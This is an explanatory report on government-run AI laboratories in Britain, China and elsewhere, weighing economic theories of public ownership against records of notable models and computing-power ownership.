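# State-run AI labs outside the United States and what they show about government capacity

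## What counts as a state AI lab, and what it is compared with

Governments in China, Britain, the Gulf and continental Europe have founded or funded laboratories that work on artificial intelligence. Proposals to nationalise AI developers depend on whether a government-run developer could keep up with private companies. This has not been tested directly, because the companies that build the most capable models are private and no government has yet taken one over. The nearest evidence comes from a mixed group of state-backed bodies. Several are large, but most do work rather different from that of OpenAI or Anthropic.

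A state lab is an AI research or development body that a government created, owns or mainly funds. A private developer is a privately controlled company that trains its own large models. The frontier is the level of the most capable models at a given date. Government backing can range from a line in a ministry's budget to a block of shares, so it helps to ask who owns each lab, who funds it and who appoints its head.

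### Five forms of state lab

The tie is closest where the lab is part of the government. Britain's AI Security Institute, which opened in November 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI, has no owner apart from the state. It puts its funding at £66 million a financial year and has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. The government picks the director through a civil service competition. *Director AISI*, the institute's June 2026 advertisement for the job, describes a post with about 200 staff and a co-leader, the Chief Research Officer. Ministers can move such a unit at will. In July 2026 the government decided to scrap the science and technology ministry that housed the institute, as MLex reported in *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). Three days later, ministers confirmed in the UK government's *AI to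 power change at the heart of government* that responsibility for the institute would pass to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet.

A government can also found an institute and give it some independence, as Guangdong province and the city of Shenzhen did in 2018 with Peng Cheng Laboratory. The provincial government owns the lab, according to *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a brief from the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS). The lab is one of what Chinese officials call new research and development institutes, which governments found to produce breakthroughs and bring them to market.

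Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou is harder to classify. When it opened in September 2017, the provincial government, Zhejiang University and the technology company Alibaba had jointly invested in it, according to China Daily's *Zhejiang sets up new AI research lab* (2017). A recruitment notice from Zhejiang Lab (2021) lists the same three as founders and describes the lab as non-profit. However, Yicai Global's *China’s Zhejiang appoints Alibaba Cloud’s founder as director* lists the province as sponsor and the university as co-organiser, and does not include Alibaba among the backers. The appointment is more informative than the list of investors, because the province named the new director, Wang Jian, even though he had founded Alibaba's cloud business.

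Beijing's city government chose a looser arrangement. Together with China's science ministry, it established the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in November 2018. The academy had public funding and, according to DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020), backers that included Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Baidu, ByteDance and Xiaomi. Its first dean, Huang Tiejun, was a Peking University professor. *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* (Deng, 2018) described the academy as a new research and development institution under the direction of the city and its Haidian district. Peng Cheng Laboratory has the same official label, so the two differ more in their range of backers and in their purpose.

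Beijing now has ten institutions of this type. The Beijing Municipal Government's *10 New-Type R&D Institutions Give Rise to a Beijing Model* (2026), the city's account of its own policy, says they receive stable long-term funding, have more freedom to choose topics and spend money, and are evaluated only at widely spaced milestones. For comparisons with companies, Huang's view of the academy's task matters more. Peking University's Brain-inspired Lab's *Huang Tiejun* (2025) quotes him describing it as "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do," so a lab with that task may trail companies on every product and still be doing what its founders asked.

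State-owned enterprises, companies whose controlling owner is a government, are less directly tied to the ministry. They earn revenue from customers, and the state exercises control through its shares and its choice of executives. MERICS found that China Telecom, for instance, was among the firms building computing centres for AI. In July 2023, Chinese authorities chose China Mobile, another state-owned enterprise, as one of six companies to develop national standards for large language models.

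The remaining form has no single owner. Public universities pool their researchers and train a model on a supercomputer the state has already paid for, as the two Swiss federal institutes of technology, in Zurich and Lausanne, have done. Public research budgets pay for the work and each university manages its own staff, so there may be no lab head whom a minister could appoint or dismiss.

State funding alone does not make a lab a state lab. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of a hedge fund, closed a funding round of more than 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in June 2026, and a national investment fund reportedly supplied roughly 1 billion yuan of it. Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek’s Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale* reports that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, keeps all of the voting power. DeepSeek counts as private by its ownership, its funding and how its head is chosen.

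### Building models and evaluating them

State labs do two jobs that are easily confused. One is to build models. Peng Cheng Laboratory has trained its own, PengCheng Mind, and the Beijing academy is still releasing new work. At its June 2026 conference, the academy's researchers presented a series of models and four agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks (郑, 2026, *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期*). One agent helps doctors read heart scans.

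The other job is to evaluate models built by others, which is what the AI Security Institute does. Companies give its researchers access to new models, often before release. The researchers measure how much a model could help with a cyberattack, how well its safeguards resist misuse, and whether it behaves as its developer intended.

An evaluator needs skilled people, a moderate amount of computing power and access to a model, which requires permission. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. A builder doesn't need that permission but has to pay for all of its training, including failed attempts. DeepSeek is known for its low costs, but even the lowest estimate of its annual spending is more than three times the institute's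 £66 million a year (roughly $90 million).

Success at evaluating AI models is therefore weak evidence that a government could build them. Both jobs draw on the same labour market, so if a ministry can hire and keep people whom OpenAI or Google DeepMind would also hire, there is some reason to think a public developer could find staff. But success in hiring is no evidence that the ministry could buy tens of thousands of chips, keep them running, and risk a large part of its budget on a training run that might fail.

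Peng Cheng Laboratory is a more complicated case because it also lends its machines to others. Its computer, the Cloud Brain, has helped Huawei and Baidu train language models, according to MERICS's *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*. A Huawei model trained on a state lab's computer is good evidence that the state can build the computer, but much weaker evidence about the lab's own researchers.

### What training a large model takes

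A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, developers collect an enormous amount of text and split it into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model predicts each token from the ones before it. Software compares the prediction with the real text, calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Large models go through trillions of tokens. The resulting model can continue a text but is a poor assistant, so developers train it further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its answers, and tasks such as programming where a computer can check whether the answer works.

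Two numbers largely determine the computing bill for the first and longest stretch of this work. If *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens, the compute *C*, counted in arithmetic operations, is about

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Producing a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out the corrections takes about twice as many operations, which adds 4.

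Training a small model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰), or 1.2 × 10²⁰, operations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100, would finish in 300,000 seconds, or about three and a half days. With 100 times the parameters and 100 times the text, the computation grows 10,000-fold, and the same chip would need about 95 years. Training a model that large therefore requires thousands of chips working together and engineers who can keep them synchronized.

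For newer mixture-of-experts models, *N* should include only the parameters that process any one token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses roughly 37 billion at a time, which lowers the estimate by a factor of about 18. The formula also leaves out later training, failed experiments and the computing needed to run the finished model for users. A person close to DeepSeek told Tech Buzz China that a frontier training run costs the company only tens of millions of dollars, out of yearly spending of $300–500 million. On those figures, a government that budgeted for only one training run would cover a small fraction of a lab's yearly spending.

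Staff can be harder to secure than money. Liang told investors in May 2026 that keeping his team together mattered more than funds and that losing staff was DeepSeek's biggest risk. One of its researchers had left for ByteDance on a package reportedly worth close to 100 million yuan ($14 million) a year, far more than any civil service pay scale offers. A government might have an advantage in data, since it holds records that companies cannot collect from the web. Beijing's city government has opened some public datasets for model training.

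### Chips, export controls and open weights

Most developers train on specialised chips from the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted the sale of the most advanced ones to China. In October 2023, the US Commerce Department extended the rules to Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips and required licences for exports to 43 more countries, so that Chinese buyers could not go through third parties. The US has since revised the details. In mid-2026, Tech Buzz China observed that American labs could still go on adding chips while Chinese labs had far fewer options. The main Chinese substitute is Ascend, a line of chips from Huawei. The Commerce Department has also put Peng Cheng Laboratory on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

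Export controls on chips make Chinese state labs hard to judge. If one trails OpenAI, the cause may be public ownership or the chips, and a direct comparison cannot separate the two. A Chinese company under the same controls is a better comparison, though the hardware can still differ. DeepSeek still does much of its training on Nvidia chips, while Zhipu trained its GLM-5 models on Huawei's Ascend chips. Zhipu is therefore the fairer match for a state lab that depends on Huawei.

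Both companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The leading American companies keep the parameters of their best models to themselves and sell access over the internet. Open weights help outside testers, who need nobody's permission, but they also make it harder to tell who is responsible for a model's quality. A lab can take another developer's parameters, train them a little further and release the result under a new name, so a state lab's good score may be due mostly to a private developer's training run. The best free model is also a baseline for state labs. A lab whose model cannot beat it has added little to what its government could already do, although it may have gained experienced staff and a working computer.

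### The private frontier in late 2026

American companies, led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most advanced AI models. According to Tech Buzz China, the leading American labs spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute alone. Anthropic has reportedly committed about $15 billion a year to a single supplier, SpaceX, which is 30 to 50 times DeepSeek's estimated total spending.

The lead that comes with this spending is several months. The AI Security Institute found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 performed about as well on tests of hacking ability as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Weijin Research, an analysis firm cited by Tech Buzz China, put DeepSeek's V4 about seven months behind on average and attributed the gap to data quality, training environments and business demand as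 well as compute.

The two figures give a rough baseline for China, although neither measures a state lab and hacking is only one skill. A Chinese state lab that matched the best Chinese companies would still be about half a year behind the Americans, so only a longer delay could count as evidence against public ownership.

The pace of AI development may also be changing in a way that favours whoever is ahead. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs part of a letter from the AI Security Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. In the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the directors write that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They call how far it will go "highly uncertain".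 If the effect is large, a lab without its own frontier model falls further behind every month, whoever owns it. It could use an open-weight model in the same way, but on the institute's figures that model would be several months behind the leading companies' models.

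## Why theory predicts that public labs will trail, or will not

Economists have argued for decades about whether governments can run organisations that innovate. They had prisons, schools, drug companies and Soviet industry in mind, so their conclusions should be applied carefully to AI labs. Most of the case against public labs concerns hiring, the difficulty of stopping failing projects, and weak signals about what works. There is also a reasonable case for the state on each of these points.

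### Pay and mission

Governments usually set salaries by grade, so that pay stays comparable across thousands of officials. A minister who pays one AI researcher ten times the normal rate has to defend it in public, and other staff will ask for the same. Salaries therefore stay close to the scale while private offers rise, and the researchers with the best offers leave or never apply. Those who remain have fewer strong colleagues, which makes the lab less attractive to the next candidate. Slow hiring makes this worse. If a competition, a pay approval and a security check take several months, the candidates with the most offers are the most likely to have accepted another job by the end.

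Private pay offers have risen. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) tracked 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The top 1% of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a fivefold increase since 2001. The study compares industry with universities, not government labs, but few public pay scales could cover a gap that large. At the extreme, Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026).

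Researchers also care about what they work on. Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, modelled workers who want their employer's project to succeed. A worker chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability of success, at a personal cost of *e*²/2. The employer pays a basic wage *w*, plus a bonus *b* if the project succeeds. A worker who shares the employer's mission gets a further benefit from success, worth *θ*, and so chooses *e* = *b* + *θ*. When the worker has a good outside offer, worth *u*, the smallest bonus that keeps them is

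*b* = √(2(*u* − *w*)) − *θ*

Each extra unit of *θ* reduces the bonus the employer has to pay by one unit, so a lab whose staff believe in its mission can pay less for the same effort. But the bonus also depends on *u*, so it has to rise when private firms raise their offers, and a ministry that can't raise it loses the worker. Besley and Ghatak use this to explain why British public bodies took an interest in private-style incentives in the 1990s, when the country returned to full employment and private wages rose.

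Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, measured a similar trade-off among postdoctoral biologists. Many had several job offers, so Stern could hold ability constant by comparing offers to the same person. Firms that let their scientists publish paid about 25% less on average. This figure is a rough guide to how much pay AI researchers would give up for public service, since they may differ from biologists and freedom to publish is not the same thing as public service.

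An example with illustrative figures shows how much a sense of mission could help a state lab recruit. A candidate joins if the mission is worth more to them than the gap between private and public pay. Suppose the mission is worth $100,000 a year to the average candidate, with most valuing it at less than that and a few at much more. If these values follow an exponential distribution, which has this shape, the share who accept at an annual pay gap of *G* dollars is exp(−*G*/100,000).

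| Pay gap per year | Share who accept | Recruits from 5,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 61% | about 3,000 |
| $100,000 | 37% | about 1,800 |
| $200,000 | 14% | about 680 |
| $400,000 | 2% | about 90 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.005% | probably none |

A lab that needed 200 researchers could hire them all as long as the pay gap stayed below about $320,000. That result depends heavily on the few people who care most. If the values were instead spread evenly from zero to $200,000, the average would be the same, but nobody would accept a post at a gap of $200,000.

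The gap is also wider for the best researchers. If 4,900 of the candidates faced a gap of $100,000 and the top 100 faced one of $1 million, about 1,800 people would accept, almost certainly none from the top 100. The lab would look fully staffed but lack the people companies pay the most to hire. Researchers with higher offers may be willing to give up more pay for the mission. But even if someone with a $2 million offer accepted the 25% discount that Stern found, the lab would have to pay $1.5 million.

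Private firms can have missions too, as Besley and Ghatak acknowledge. Researchers who care about AI safety can work on it at Anthropic, so a ministry benefits only from the extra value they place on doing that work for a government. That value can fall suddenly. If a new minister changes the lab's purpose, the model implies that existing staff lose motivation and that the lab recovers only as it recruits people who prefer the new purpose.

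### Budgets that survive failure

A state lab that runs out of money can usually ask its ministry for more, whereas a company in the same position closes. János Kornai, a Hungarian economist who studied socialist economies, called this a soft budget constraint, meaning that managers expect someone else to cover their losses.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a lab spends $10 million on the first year of a project and learns that the idea is poor. Finishing would cost another $10 million and produce something worth $12 million. The whole project would lose $8 million, but the first $10 million is already spent, so finishing brings in $2 million more than it costs. A funder with enough money will therefore pay. Researchers who expect this have less reason to drop a weak idea early. *Disruptive innovation and R&D ownership structures*, a study of research ownership and drug discovery,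 argues that this matters most for very uncertain research, because the only way to learn which projects are good is to try them.

Governments that can't commit to stopping bad projects tend to screen projects in advance. *Innovation and Bureaucracy under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints* (Qian and Xu, 1998) argues that this screening delays innovation, rejects some promising projects and can leave fewer running in parallel. The loss is larger when people know little about a project beforehand and when the early research is cheap. Qian and Xu use this to explain why centralised economies did badly in computers but not in nuclear technology or aerospace.

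AI development resembles both kinds of industry. A large training run is expensive but mostly follows a known method, and a planner can estimate its computing cost in advance. Finding a better method takes many small experiments, most of which fail. A state lab might therefore be good at building a large computer and reproducing existing models, but much worse at working out how to improve on them.

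The evidence from drugs is suggestive but hard to interpret. *Disruptive innovation and R&D ownership structures* counts the new types of drug molecule that the US regulator approved between 1998 and 2018. American firms introduced 56% of them, and no company in a current or former socialist economy discovered any. Those economies also differed in wealth, scientific training and ties to the American market, so the count can't isolate the effect of state ownership. The study's findings on large private companies are more useful. It treats big corporations as having a soft budget problem too, and finds that drug companies with more outside research alliances, often with small firms, discovered more new molecules. If this is right, large companies that develop AI, such as Google, share some of the weakness of a government ministry.

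Private AI developers have not had especially hard budgets either. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025 and notes that Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026. It also says borrowing is far ahead of earnings, which leaves the labs dependent on investors' confidence. Investors can withdraw more easily than a ministry can, but until they do, a private lab, like a public one, can keep a failing project going.

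A budget that tolerates failure can also help research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on grants from the US National Institutes of Health, which had short review cycles, fixed deliverables and little tolerance of failure. The Hughes scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and explored newer lines of work. However, Hughes is a private charity, while the NIH is a government agency. Public labs get funding like Hughes's only if the government sets it up that way, as Beijing's city government says it has done for its institutes.

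Advance screening also lets politics into the choice of projects. *DeepSeek's success masks China's weakening innovation model* (Groenewegen-Lau, 2025) argues that Chinese government investment funds allocate money on political grounds and that many of their projects fail to advance innovation. It is a short commentary and does not measure how much is lost. Still, a lab that depends on one political sponsor has a reason to propose projects the sponsor favors.

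### Several goals and few customers

State labs often have many jobs. A ministry may want its lab to train a good model, lend computers to local firms, support domestic chipmakers, educate students and advise officials. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows why such a mixture weakens incentives. In its main example, teachers who are paid according to pupils' test scores may spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which standardised tests barely measure. A fixed salary can then be better than any bonus, even though test scores are easy to observe and teachers respond to money.

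Benchmark scores in an AI lab are like test scores in a school. If the ministry rewards them strongly, the lab neglects its other duties, but without strong rewards nobody has much reason to raise them. The flat pay that critics of public bodies complain about may therefore be a sensible response to a badly designed job. Holmstrom and Milgrom propose putting the easily measured tasks in one job with strong incentives and the rest in another. A government could do something similar by founding a lab whose only task is to train a model. Google also has many goals, so the problem depends more on how a lab is organised than on who owns it.

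Customers solve part of the measurement problem for companies. A developer that sells access to its model can see which tasks people pay for, where they give up and when they switch to a competitor. Revenue also helps it decide how much to spend on the next model. A lab without a product has to rely on benchmarks and expert opinion, and benchmarks become less informative once developers train for them. Private labs may have this problem too, since Weijin Research attributes DeepSeek's lag partly to weak business demand. A government has potential users in hospitals, tax offices and the army, but officials who must use the state's model reveal less about its quality than customers who can leave.

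A lab without customers may judge its staff by papers and prizes. Rewarding papers can work against a public lab, because publication records also help companies decide whom to recruit. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied 150,000 computer scientists and found that papers at AI conferences predicted moves to top technology firms more strongly than moves to universities.

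Freedom to choose one's own research has advantages too, and Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, worked out when they are worth the cost. In their model, a scientist may prefer either the practical approach, which could advance the project, or an alternative that won't. The chance of preferring the practical one is *α*. A university lets scientists choose and pays a wage *R*. A firm tells them what to do and has to pay more, because doing the less attractive work costs a scientist *z*. The extra pay is (1 − *α*)*z*. If the practical approach succeeds with probability *p* and success is worth *V*, then with one scientist the firm's advantage over the university is

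(1 − *α*)(*pV* − *z*)

The firm does better when *pV* is greater than *z*, so direction is worth paying for when success is valuable and close. Aghion and colleagues give the example of a drug worth $10 billion that must pass ten stages. At the last stage, wages matter much less than having everyone work on the drug. At the first stage, the chance of getting through the other nine is perhaps one in a thousand, so success at that stage is worth only about $10 million. It may then be better to employ academics at $100,000 a year than company scientists at $200,000, even if some of the academics work on something else.

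Training a frontier model is closer to the last stage, since the payoff is large and near. A state lab that lets researchers follow their interests can hire them for less, but it may get papers instead of a model. If it directs their work, it has to compete on pay. To avoid this tradeoff, it needs to find people who already want to build the public model, which means a high *α* in the formula.

Public labs also have an advantage where companies have little reason to spend. Aghion and colleagues trace this argument to the economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow, who wrote around 1960 that firms underinvest in basic research because others can use the results without paying. Companies may underinvest in safety tests, open datasets and models for languages with few speakers for the same reason. A public lab could lead the world in this work while remaining far from the frontier.

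### When public ownership does better

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, ask when a government should provide a service itself rather than pay a contractor. They assume that no contract can cover everything that matters. Whoever runs the service can put effort into improving quality or cutting costs, and some cost cuts damage quality without breaking the contract.

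Suppose a cost cut saves *s* but does damage *d*, and a quality improvement is worth *q*. A private contractor keeps the whole saving and gets half the value of the improvement by bargaining with the government, for a total of *s* + *q*/2. A public employee needs permission for any change and receives (*λ*/2)(*s* − *d* + *q*), where *λ* is the share of an idea's value that the government would lose if the employee left.

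Suppose that skipping some safety tests saves $10 million, does $9 million of harm and takes effort that costs the manager $2 million, for a net loss of $1 million. The contractor skips the tests because it still gains $8 million after the cost of effort. The employee doesn't, because they would receive at most $500,000, which is less than the effort costs. Now take a quality improvement worth $10 million that costs $3 million in effort. The contractor makes the improvement because it receives $5 million, but an employee with a *λ* of 0.5 would receive only $2.5 million and so doesn't make it.

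Public provision therefore does better when cost-cutting does serious harm that a contract can't prevent, and when innovation matters little. Hart and colleagues assign weapons production to private companies, because innovation is very important there and a buyer can write performance requirements into the contract. They assign the armed forces, nuclear weapons and foreign policy to the government. A company that owned nuclear weapons could threaten to withhold them in an emergency. A government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but it would have to wait for a company to break its contract before dismissing it.

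Frontier AI has some features that favor private ownership and others that favor public ownership. Innovation is central, and a government can specify test scores in a contract, as it can specify a missile's performance. However, careful safety work is expensive, hard to specify and easy to cut. And if the models became powerful enough, their owner might be able to extract concessions from the state. On this theory, the best argument for public ownership would hold even if the public lab's models were somewhat worse. A lag of some months would therefore not refute the argument, though supporters of public ownership have to count the delay as a disadvantage.

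The private advantage in innovation may also be smaller in AI than in other industries. When an employee is irreplaceable, *λ* is 1 and the reward for improving quality is *q*/2 under either owner. Top AI researchers are unusually hard to replace, so a state lab could in principle give them incentives as strong as a company's. But employees collect that reward by bargaining for more money, which a fixed pay scale rules out. In the model, however, the government is the only customer, whereas AI companies compete for millions of users, and Hart and colleagues think competition generally strengthens the case for private provision.

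The state's formal powers could matter most in securing computing power. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $380 billion on AI in 2025, and Schneier on Security puts expected spending for 2026 at $650 billion. To match that, a public budget would have to be very large and grow by about 70% in a year. A government that controls the supply of chips could instead give its own project priority. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led public-private partnership that would receive the most advanced chips before anyone else. The paper concedes that the partnership would be more bureaucratic than market development, but its rivals would have to wait for hardware. Britain and China can't make American companies wait for chips, so their labs' records provide little evidence of how well this would work.

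### Predictions the record could contradict

These theories predict the direction of each effect but not its size. In the hiring example, raising the average value that researchers place on the mission from $100,000 to $200,000 increases the share who accept a $400,000 pay gap from 2% to 14%, or from about 90 recruits to about 680. Theory can't be used to determine which average is right for AI researchers, or whether losing the ten best people would delay a lab by a month or by two years. Some of the effects also offset each other, so even the direction of the total effect is uncertain.

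The record of state-run labs can help us choose between theories only if the theories make different predictions. A late or mediocre model is consistent with nearly every argument against public labs, and also with a shortage of chips. The predictions below are more specific.

| Mechanism | What the record should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay scales and slow hiring | State labs fill junior posts but lose senior researchers to companies | Senior researchers leave companies for state labs and stay for years |
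| Staff who value the mission | State labs recruit below market pay, and departures rise when ministers change the purpose | Pay alone explains who joins and who leaves |
| Public budgets that grow slowly | A state lab buys one large computer, then falls behind as companies keep buying chips | Its computing power grows as fast as theirs |
| Soft budgets | State labs run few experiments in parallel and keep weak models going | They drop failing projects as quickly as companies do |
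| Patient money | Labs with long funding produce new methods that companies later adopt | They mostly copy company designs |
| Several goals | Labs with one main task come closer to the frontier than labs with many | The number of tasks makes no difference |
| No customers | State models do well on familiar benchmarks and worse on new tests or in daily use | They do equally well on tests their builders had not seen |
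| Rewards for papers | State labs publish a lot but release few models that outsiders use | Outsiders use their models widely |
| Goods that markets underfund | State labs lead in areas such as safety testing or neglected languages | Companies do better there too |

Staffing records are especially useful, because a lab can lose its best researchers a year or more before its models show it.

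## Who trains the large models and who owns the computers

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, classed 95 AI models from 2025 as notable. Companies built 87 of them, companies and universities built five together, a university built one alone, and other kinds of organisation built two. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey that draws on Epoch's records, puts the industry share at 91.6%.

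The index has no category for governments, but if state labs had built all eight of the models outside the industry category, their share would be 8.4%. The index also names 20 organisations behind the year's notable models, and none is a dedicated government lab. Tsinghua University, a Chinese state university with four models, counts as academia.

Industry's share has grown steadily over the past decade, according to Stanford HAI, but exact figures for earlier years are harder to establish. Data Party THU's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape* gives about 60% for 2023, but it is a second-hand source, and its count of Chinese models differs from the index's. Epoch also keeps adding older models, so the shares for past years can change between editions.

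### What qualifies as notable

Epoch's staff find models through literature reviews, conference papers, news coverage and a weekly automated web search. By November 2026 they had recorded more than 3,700 models, according to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*. Fewer than a third of these models are notable.

A model qualifies if it has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, the best results of its time on a recognised benchmark, or comparable historical importance. It also qualifies if its training cost more than $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. Epoch's staff can add other models at their discretion.

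These tests favour developers that are first, rich or popular. If a state lab matched a company's model a year later, at low cost, for a few thousand officials, the model would probably not appear in the count, even though it would be useful evidence that a government can build one. A low count therefore means that state labs produce few leading or widely used models, and it is weaker evidence about their technical skill. The citation test suits labs that mainly publish papers, and it has become stricter. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, an earlier version of the rules, required only 1,000 citations.

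### Counting a joint model

In December 2021, Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state lab, announced ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a Chinese language model with 260 billion parameters (technical paper, *ERNIE 3.0 Titan*, 2021). Synced (2021), a technology news site, reported that the model relied on the lab's Cloud Brain II computer and Baidu's PaddlePaddle software. The model is on Epoch's list of notable models, but it isn't obvious whether to count it as Baidu's, the lab's or both.

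Epoch AI sorts models by the employers of their authors. It counts a model as a collaboration between industry and academia when at least 30% of the authors come from each. On a paper with 20 authors, the model would count as a collaboration if six were from a university and the rest from a company, but as a company model if only five were from a university.

Peng Cheng Laboratory is neither a company nor a university, and Epoch's documentation doesn't list a label for governments. GDELT Cloud's *AI models catalog*, a data company's guide to the same records, does list one and allows a model to have several labels. Our World in Data then moves any combination of labels with fewer than 20 notable models into "Other". Its earlier charts grouped government labs with non-profits and research collectives. Readers can't tell from any of these charts how many government models there are.

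The table applies several possible rules to ERNIE 3.0 Titan.

| Rule | Where the model goes |
|---|---|
| Treat the lab as a university that supplied under 30% of the authors | Industry |
| Treat the lab as a university that supplied 30% or more | Industry–academia collaboration |
| Treat the lab as government, in a rare combination with industry | Other |
| Credit whoever owned the computer | State |
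| Give every developer full credit | Once for Baidu, once for the state |

The choice hardly affects the industry share, since moving one model out of 95 changes it by about one percentage point. It affects the state count much more, because if state labs had two notable models in a year, a third would raise their total by half. China probably has other such cases. Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, studied 26 large Chinese models and stressed the role of collaboration between government, industry and universities.

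### Public and private shares of computing power

In 2019, governments and universities owned about 60% of the AI computing power that researchers could trace, and companies owned less than 40%. By 2025, companies owned about 80%, and governments and universities about 15%. These figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), for which Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled a dataset of about 500 machines from news articles, company announcements, technical papers and existing lists of supercomputers. They looked up each machine's chips, owner and location by hand. They included a machine if it had chips suited to AI and, when it opened, at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI machine.

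Public owners kept buying larger machines throughout the period. The performance of their leading systems grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, faster than the world's top conventional supercomputer, which grew by a factor of 1.45 a year between 1994 and 2023. But the leading company systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year. At those rates, the ratio of company to public performance grows about eightfold in six years. This fits the prediction that a public lab's computing power falls behind because its budget grows slowly, though it doesn't explain the slow budget growth.

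The dataset by Pilz and colleagues covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing power, including about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true private share is probably higher than the dataset shows. A shift of computing power towards the United States can't explain much of the change, because the American share was about 70% in 2019 and 75% in 2025.

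The ownership labels have some of the same problems as the model labels. Pilz and colleagues count a machine as public if a government or a university owns it, which would include a private university. They count it as mixed if it has owners from both sectors, or if a government paid more than 25% of the cost of a private project. Mixed machines make up the remaining 5% or so. Counting them all as public would raise the public share to about 20%, still a third of its 2019 level.

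The ownership labels can matter more for individual countries. In its table of computing clusters, Epoch AI labels a machine owned by Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, as private, and projects of G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia as mixed. Epoch removes the names of Chinese machines to protect its sources. One confirmed Chinese system, with the computing power of about 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips, has mixed ownership, but outsiders can't tell which lab or company it belongs to.

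Epoch AI has since retired this dataset. Its newer figures track who owns the chips but don't separate public owners from private ones. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Public bodies therefore owned less than 29%, and probably far less, since the remainder also includes chips belonging to xAI, smaller cloud companies and Chinese firms.

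A developer can rent computers instead of owning them. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their computing power from cloud providers. A state lab could rent too, if its government were willing to pay and to depend on a private supplier. The ownership shares are therefore a poor measure of how much computing power a state lab could use, although they indicate how much governments have chosen to buy.

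### The largest machines

Epoch compares machines that use different chips by calculating each machine's H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format suited to AI. The table uses Epoch's figures, except for the Colossus chip count, which comes from Pilz and colleagues.

| Machine | Owner | Opened | H100-equivalents |
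|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, United States | xAI | 2024 | about 200,000 |
| El Capitan, United States | Department of Energy | November 2024 | 44,000 |
| JUPITER, Germany | EuroHPC and the Jülich centre | June 2025 | 24,000 |
| Cluster that trained GPT-4, United States | Microsoft and OpenAI | 2022 | 7,900 |
| Alps (first phase), Switzerland | Federal institutes of technology | June 2024 | 6,400 |
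| Isambard-AI, Britain | UK Research and Innovation | June 2025 | 5,400 |

In March 2025, the largest known public machine, El Capitan, had 22% of the computing power of the largest known private one. The gap has since widened. xAI planned a second site, Colossus 2, with 550,000 chips, equal to about 1.4 million H100s, or roughly 30 times El Capitan's computing power. By September 2026 the site was the largest AI data centre in operation, with an estimated 946 megawatts of electrical power for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. El Capitan's capacity is 35 megawatts. Governments may have opened larger machines since Epoch retired its list, but a machine twice the size of El Capitan would still be far smaller than Colossus 2.

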